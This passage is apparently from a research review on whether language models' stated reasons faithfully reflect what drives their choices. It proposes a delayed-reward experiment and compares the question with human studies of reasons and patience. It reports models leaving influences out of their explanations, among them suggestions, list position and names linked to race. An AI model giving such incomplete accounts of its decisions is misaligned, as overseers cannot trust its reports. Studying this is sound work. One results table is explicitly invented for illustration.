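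Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. They scored the model by averaging its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would earn 0.50. It scored 0.74 in its reasoning but only 0.50 in the final line that the user reads. Training the final line directly raised that score to 0.86. A study that collected reasons only from the final answer could therefore miss an influence that the model had acknowledged in its reasoning. Because this model was specially trained, the gap may be a different size in others.

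In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found another gap between recognising an influence and mentioning it. They inserted words into questions, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". A faithful explanation would mention the added word if and only if it had changed the model's decision. Two models with 8 billion parameters learned to predict fairly well which insertions had changed their decisions, but rarely mentioned the right ones when explaining themselves. Training that directly rewarded the explanations raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66.

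Both kinds of training had limited reach. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on users' suggestions, it became worse at acknowledging the influence of search results. Similarly, a model trained to acknowledge the influence of suggestions might not mention that the order of two rewards affected its choice.

Researchers can test only the influences they think of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) widens the search by having language models propose possible influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It then varies each one and looks for effects that the models' reasoning never mentions. Some models favoured candidates with names associated with Black people without mentioning this in their reasoning.

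### What incomplete reasons are good for

Stated reasons can improve predictions even when they only partly match the attributes that drive a model's choices, so they shouldn't be discarded. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answered a question and explained its answer, and a second model tried to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved these predictions for every model in the study. A model's own explanations also contained information that an outside observer couldn't supply.

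*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) provides similar evidence. After training, models explained their own dependence on parts of the input better than other models could explain it, even when those models were more capable.

An incomplete list of reasons may be enough for Goli and Singh, who wanted only hypotheses to test. But stated reasons are a poor substitute for testing, because models tend to cite respectable considerations, such as a candidate's skills, and leave out embarrassing or arbitrary ones, such as gender or position in a list.

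### An experiment with delayed rewards

None of the three main studies (Freedman and Toni, Plunkett and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues) offered models a choice between sooner and later rewards. Goli and Singh did, but they never varied risk, opportunity cost or urgent need in the question, so their data can't show whether any of these factors drove the models' choices.

An experiment could vary all three. Take $1,000 in one month or $1,562 in 25 months, which again pays 25% a year for the wait, and add one statement from each row of this table:

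| Attribute | Statement that favours waiting | Statement that favours the sooner option |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A bank guarantees both payments | One in five of the later payments never arrives |
| Investment return | Savings earn 5% a year | Savings earn 40% a year |
| Present need | All bills are paid | A $1,000 bill is due in five weeks, with no other way to pay it |

The risk of non-payment lowers the average value of the later reward to $1,250, a return of about 12% a year. At 40%, the $1,000 would grow to $1,960 by the time the $1,562 arrived. Each statement therefore gives a sensible chooser a reason to reconsider.

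The statements combine into eight versions of the question. The model would answer each one with direct prompting and with chain-of-thought prompting, which makes 16 conditions. The researchers could then fit

P(later) = σ(β₀ + β₁G + β₂I + β₃N + R × (γ₀ + γ₁G + γ₂I + γ₃N))

G, I and N are 1 when the statements about payment, investment and need, respectively, favour waiting, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 when the model reasons first. The β values give the weight of each attribute without reasoning, and the γ values give the change in that weight when the model reasons. For example, a positive γ₁ would mean that reasoning makes the guarantee matter more.

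The reasons should come from a separate, neutral version of the prompt that mentions none of the three attributes. A prompt that mentions an unpaid bill will produce reasons about it, whether or not the bill affects the choice. In the neutral version, the model has to generate the considerations itself, as GPT-4 did. Coders would record which option each reason favoured.

The main test is whether the reasons predict which change moves the choice. These results for two models are invented:

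| Attribute | Responses citing it in favour of the sooner option (both models) | Increase in later choices when it favours waiting, model X | Same increase, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 70% | 30 points | 3 points |
| Investment return | 40% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Present need | 10% | 4 points | 28 points |

The two models give identical reasons, but only model X's are faithful. Model Y's reasons mention risk, but its choices depend on need. Three attributes are too few for a meaningful correlation within one model, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison across many models and offers.

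A model that always waits for 25% a year can't become more patient when a bank guarantees the payment, so the researchers should first find each model's indifference point and set the later reward near it. They should also balance the order of the options and of the statements, and include an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the envelope, to see how much any added sentence changes the choice. The model must allow users to switch its reasoning off. Where the full reasoning is available, it would be worth coding separately from the final answer, given the gap Zhou and colleagues found.

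With 200 answers per condition, or 3,200 per model, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 7 percentage points in the share of later choices when a guarantee is added under one prompting method. It could detect a difference of about 10 points between the guarantee's effects under the two methods. The answers should cover different amounts and wordings, because repeating one question may add little information. When Baig and colleagues retested commercial models in the hotel study, each model gave the same recommendation all five times.

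Comparing the prompting methods would be the most informative part. If the reasons predicted the effects equally well under both methods, the model would have been responding to those attributes anyway, and the writing would only describe them. If the reasons predicted the effects only when the model reasoned first, writing about a consideration would seem to give it weight. If the guarantee changed the choice under both methods in a model that never mentioned risk, the model's reasons would have left out something that affected its choice whether or not it reasoned first.

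## Experiments on people who give reasons before choosing

Goli and Singh hoped that GPT-4's reasons would suggest hypotheses about people. Psychologists were collecting people's reasons for choosing sooner or later rewards long before language models could generate reasons. In some experiments, they also changed the order of the reasons or reminded people of a particular consideration, and measured whether this changed how patient people were.

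### Listing thoughts before a choice

People usually demand a lot of extra money to put off a reward, but will give up much less to bring a later one forward. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, explain the difference with query theory, which holds that people construct their preferences from memory when they need them. In this account, someone choosing between taking money now and waiting first recalls reasons for the option they already expect to receive, then reasons for the other. Recalling the first set makes the second harder to recall, and the balance of reasons influences the choice.

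To test this, the researchers told half of 176 online volunteers that they might receive a $50 gift certificate that day, which they could exchange for a larger one in three months. They told the other half that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, which they could exchange for a smaller one that day. Before choosing, the participants typed their thoughts one at a time. They wrote 3.6 thoughts on average, and later marked which option each thought favoured.

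People who could delay the $50 were much less patient. Their average answers imply a discount rate of about 194% a year, compared with 75% for people who could bring the $75 forward. They also wrote a larger share of thoughts favouring the sooner option (39% against 28%) and tended to write them earlier. The researchers measured the order with this score:

order = 2 × (median position of thoughts for waiting − median position of thoughts for the sooner option) / number of thoughts

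Someone who writes two reasons to take the money now followed by two reasons to wait scores 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The opposite order scores −1.

A measure that combined this score with the share of thoughts for the sooner option correlated with impatience at 0.54, so it accounted for about 29% of the variation between people. When Weber and colleagues took the thoughts into account, the difference in impatience between the group delaying a reward and the group bringing one forward shrank by only about a quarter. The rest of the difference may have come from considerations that people didn't write down, or from something other than reasons.

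Goli and Singh's topic model could not have found this pattern in GPT-4's explanations, because it ignores the order of words.

### Reversing the order of the reasons

The correlation could also arise if people leaned towards an option first and then wrote thoughts to match. In a second experiment with 112 people, Weber and colleagues therefore controlled the order themselves. Everyone listed reasons for both options, but half started with the option they expected to receive and half with the alternative. A third experiment, with 89 people, did not ask for any thoughts before the choice. The table converts the average answers in all three experiments to yearly discount rates:

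| What people wrote before choosing | Discount rate when delaying | Discount rate when bringing forward |
|---|---|---|
| Any thoughts, in any order | 194% | 75% |
| Reasons for the expected option first | 257% | 59% |
| Reasons for the alternative first | 144% | 108% |
| Nothing | 163% | 75% |

When people listed reasons for the alternative first, the difference between delaying and bringing forward a reward was no longer statistically significant. People deciding whether to delay valued $1,000 in three months at about $800 today if they first listed reasons for waiting, rather than about $727. Each group had only about 28 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011), a follow-up that included losses, also found that reversing the order removed the pattern it was studying.

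The second experiment is stronger evidence about reasons than the comparison between GPT-4's two prompts. Both groups wrote reasons for each option, so neither the request to reason nor the extra writing can explain why the two orders gave different results.

The first and last rows of the table suggest that listing thoughts freely did not change people's patience much. This comparison is rough because the rows come from separate experiments, though the participants came from the same pool. GPT-4, by contrast, chose the later option more than twice as often when it reasoned first.

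The third experiment also tested whether people merely write thoughts that justify their choice. After choosing, participants had to recognise typical reasons as quickly as possible. Those who could delay the reward recognised reasons for taking it now faster than those who could bring it forward, and the reverse was true of reasons for waiting. The task didn't ask participants to justify their choice, but it came afterwards, so they may have recognised some reasons faster because they had just chosen the option those reasons supported. The experiment in which the researchers set the order is better evidence that reasons affect choices.

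### How people look at the options

People can also become more patient without listing any reasons. Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, offered 193 people choices such as $42.40 today or $48.80 in four weeks. The screen hid each amount and date until the participant moved the cursor over it, so the researchers could record the order in which people looked at them.

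About half of the participants mostly compared the two amounts with each other and the two dates with each other. The others mostly looked at the amount and date of one option before moving to the next, as they would if they were working out what each option was worth. Participants who used the first approach, which the researchers call comparative search, tended to be more patient. This approach may draw attention to the extra money they would give up by choosing the sooner option.

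In a second experiment, the researchers made one approach slightly harder for each of 207 people. For half of them, a box took an extra second to open when they moved between the amount and date of the same option, which nudged them towards comparing options. For the rest, the delay came when they moved between options. The researchers estimated that the first group would want $820 today in place of $1,000 in a month (a k of about 0.007), while the second would accept $725 (a k of about 0.013).

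When the researchers asked the participants to guess what the manipulation was, only six of the 207 got it right, and most said it hadn't changed their behaviour. So an unnoticed one-second delay influenced their choices. Their reasons could still have been true. Someone might truthfully say that they took the later reward because $6.40 was worth a four-week wait, without knowing why they had compared the options that way.

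Coders could look for the same two approaches in a model's reasoning. A model that writes "562 more tokens for 24 more months" is comparing the options attribute by attribute. One that works out what 1,562 tokens in 25 months are worth today, then does the same for the 1,000, is valuing each option separately. Goli and Singh's topics do not distinguish between these approaches. Researchers could prompt a model to use one or the other to test whether the approach affects the choice when the amount of reasoning stays about the same.

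### When people's reports can mislead

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not. Similarly, when language models recommended hotels, a hotel's place in the list affected their choices, but they almost never mentioned it in their reasons.

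Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler attribute the difference to people concentrating on features that are easy to put into words. Choices about delayed rewards have no expert ranking, so it would be easy to mistake a similar shift there for an improvement.

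K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the broader criticism in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can say what is already passing through their minds without much effect on their thinking. They said that asking people to explain themselves is different, because they have to look for information they might not otherwise have considered. A 2011 meta-analysis by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supported the distinction. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on task performance, while explaining tended to improve it.

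Weber and colleagues' first experiment was close to thinking aloud, which is consistent with how little it seemed to change people's patience. Goli and Singh's instruction, "Think step by step, and explain your decision", asks for both thinking aloud and explaining. The distinction between the two is also harder to apply to a model, because even a faithful running commentary could change what the model writes next.

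### Reminders of what an option costs

Another risk is that people don't think of a consideration that would change their choice. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) asked 235 students to choose between a $700 stereo and a better one for $1,000. Some descriptions of the cheaper stereo added that it would leave the buyer $300 in cash. Half of the students also had to list every advantage and disadvantage they could think of before choosing. The table gives the share who chose the cheaper stereo:

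| | No reminder | Reminder of the $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 66% | 87% |
| Advantages and disadvantages first | 70% | 86% |

The reminder made a clear difference, but listing reasons made almost none. Of the students who listed reasons, 30% of those given the reminder mentioned something else they could buy, compared with only 13% of those not given it. The students could subtract 700 from 1,000, so they seem to have overlooked the spare money even when trying to think of everything.

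Read, Olivola and Hardisty (2017), in *The Value of Nothing*, applied this idea to delayed rewards. They reworded offers such as "$100 today or $150 in one year" to state when an option would pay nothing, without changing the payoffs. One version described the sooner option as "$100 today and $0 in one year", another described the later option as "$0 today and $150 in one year", and a third did both.

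They tested 262 British people on the 27 questions of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, with these results:

| Wording | Later options chosen |
|---|---|
| No zeros | 42% |
| Zero added to the later option | 44% |
| Zero added to the sooner option | 58% |
| Both zeros | 58% |

Reminding people that the sooner option would pay nothing later made them more patient. Reminding them that the later option would pay nothing today had no clear effect, presumably because they already knew that. The reminder about the sooner option also increased patience when both payments were in the future, as in Goli and Singh's questions.

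Such reminders probably have a smaller effect than the early experiments suggested. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments and found an average effect that would raise an option's share from 50% to about 60%. Without the original 2009 experiments, the share would rise to about 57%. The effect was smaller for delayed rewards than for purchases, but all the experiments on delayed rewards came from Read and colleagues.

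One of Goli and Singh's topics, "opportunity cost", could include either the cost of waiting or the cost of not waiting. When GPT-4 wrote about it, it discussed a cost of waiting: what else one could do with the tokens in the meantime. People in Read and colleagues' experiments already took account of the cost of waiting but gave too little attention to the cost of not waiting. A researcher testing this topic on people would therefore have to specify which cost is meant.

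New information about the costs of waiting can affect people's choices. *Effects of Opportunity Costs on Delay Discounting for Hypothetical Food and Money* (2026) cites earlier research in which stories describing high costs of waiting made people discount money more steeply. These stories add information that the offer doesn't contain, unlike a statement that an option pays $0 at the other date, which only restates the offer.

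### Impatience from difficult calculations

People may also seem impatient because they find delayed rewards hard to value. Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe someone's average answer as a compromise between the right answer for them and a default:

a = λa* + (1 − λ)d

Here a is the value people put on the later reward today, as a share of its amount. a* is the value they would give if they could work it out perfectly, and d is the answer they would give before thinking about it. The weight λ falls from 1 towards 0 as their thinking gets noisier.

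Suppose someone's true discount rate is 20% a year, λ is 0.7 and d is 0.5. They should value $100 in a month at about $98 but will say $84, which implies a discount rate of over 700% a year. They should value $100 in seven years at $28 but will say $35, which implies 16%. They look extremely impatient over a month and slightly too patient over seven years, although their true rate is the same for both.

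Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this idea with questions that involved similar calculations but no waiting. For example, they asked people to value $42 "shrunk 12 times", by 4% each time, with the result payable immediately. The correct value is 42 × 0.96¹² ≈ $25.73. Time preference, doubt about payment and urgent need do not affect this value.

The 500 participants nonetheless made the same kind of errors as in the example. They undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. In ordinary questions about delay, their implied impatience fell as the wait grew. The corresponding fall in the questions about shrinking payments was 86% as large. People's answers to matching questions of the two kinds had a correlation of 0.34.

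In a separate experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were of their valuations and repeated some of the questions. Participants expressed some doubt about most of their choices. Impatience fell as the wait grew longer, but the decline among choices that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency was only 10% as large as among the rest. Writing the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for 40 dollars, made the pattern stronger. Participants had only 25 seconds to answer these questions, so time pressure may have contributed.

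The reasons people give may leave out the main cause of their choice. Someone who refuses to wait a month for a larger reward might explain that they could need the money, when they refused mainly because they found it hard to judge how much a month's delay should matter. A guarantee of payment or a larger bank balance wouldn't remove that difficulty.

Poor arithmetic is a less likely explanation for the high short-term discount rates of some recent models, because the models that Fish and colleagues tested could apply a stated interest rate almost perfectly. It is a more plausible explanation for an older model that answers without written reasoning. A researcher could offer such a model a choice between 1,000 tokens reduced once by 1%, which leaves 990, and 1,562 tokens reduced by 1% 25 times in a row, which leaves about 1,215. If written reasoning made the model choose the larger remaining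 amount more often and also made it more patient about real delays, better calculation could explain part of the change in patience.

### Giving models the same tests

To test whether the order of reasons affects a model's choices, researchers could ask it for two reasons to wait and then two to take the sooner option, or the reverse. A change in its choices would resemble the human result but would probably have a different cause. Query theory attributes the human result to people's difficulty recalling the second set of reasons, whereas a model can still read everything it has written. Researchers should therefore also supply four fixed reasons and change only their order. If the model's choices still changed, the order itself would matter. If they changed only when the model wrote its own reasons, the first pair had probably influenced the second.

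The questions with added zeros are ready to use as reminders, and Qwen3-4B would be an interesting subject because researchers have already given it the same 27 questions. One of them offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. When the model reasoned first, it still took the $31 after the researchers raised the $85 to $620. In the new version, the model would choose between "$31 today and $0 in seven days" and the $620. If it then chose to wait, it had probably neglected what it was giving up when it first reasoned about the question. Neglect would be a less likely explanation if it still took the $31, especially if its reasoning mentioned the zero.

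Studies of reported reasons need to compare thoughts reported before a choice with thoughts reported after it. In *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, some people considering a purchase listed their thoughts before saying how likely they were to buy, and others listed them afterwards. Suppose a language model has its hidden reasoning switched off, and the reasons it writes after choosing predict its choice as well as reasons it writes beforehand. The prediction alone would then be no evidence that the earlier reasons influenced the choice.

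To test a model's reason on people, a researcher would need to check both whether people mention it and whether raising it changes their choices. For example, GPT-4 wrote more about risk when the wait was longer. To test this reason, one group could list their thoughts about waits of one month and three years, while another group could be reminded of the risk of non-payment before choosing. The two results need not agree, since few students mentioned other uses for the $300, yet a reminder of those uses changed many of their choices. A reason that people rarely give could therefore still be a useful hypothesis.
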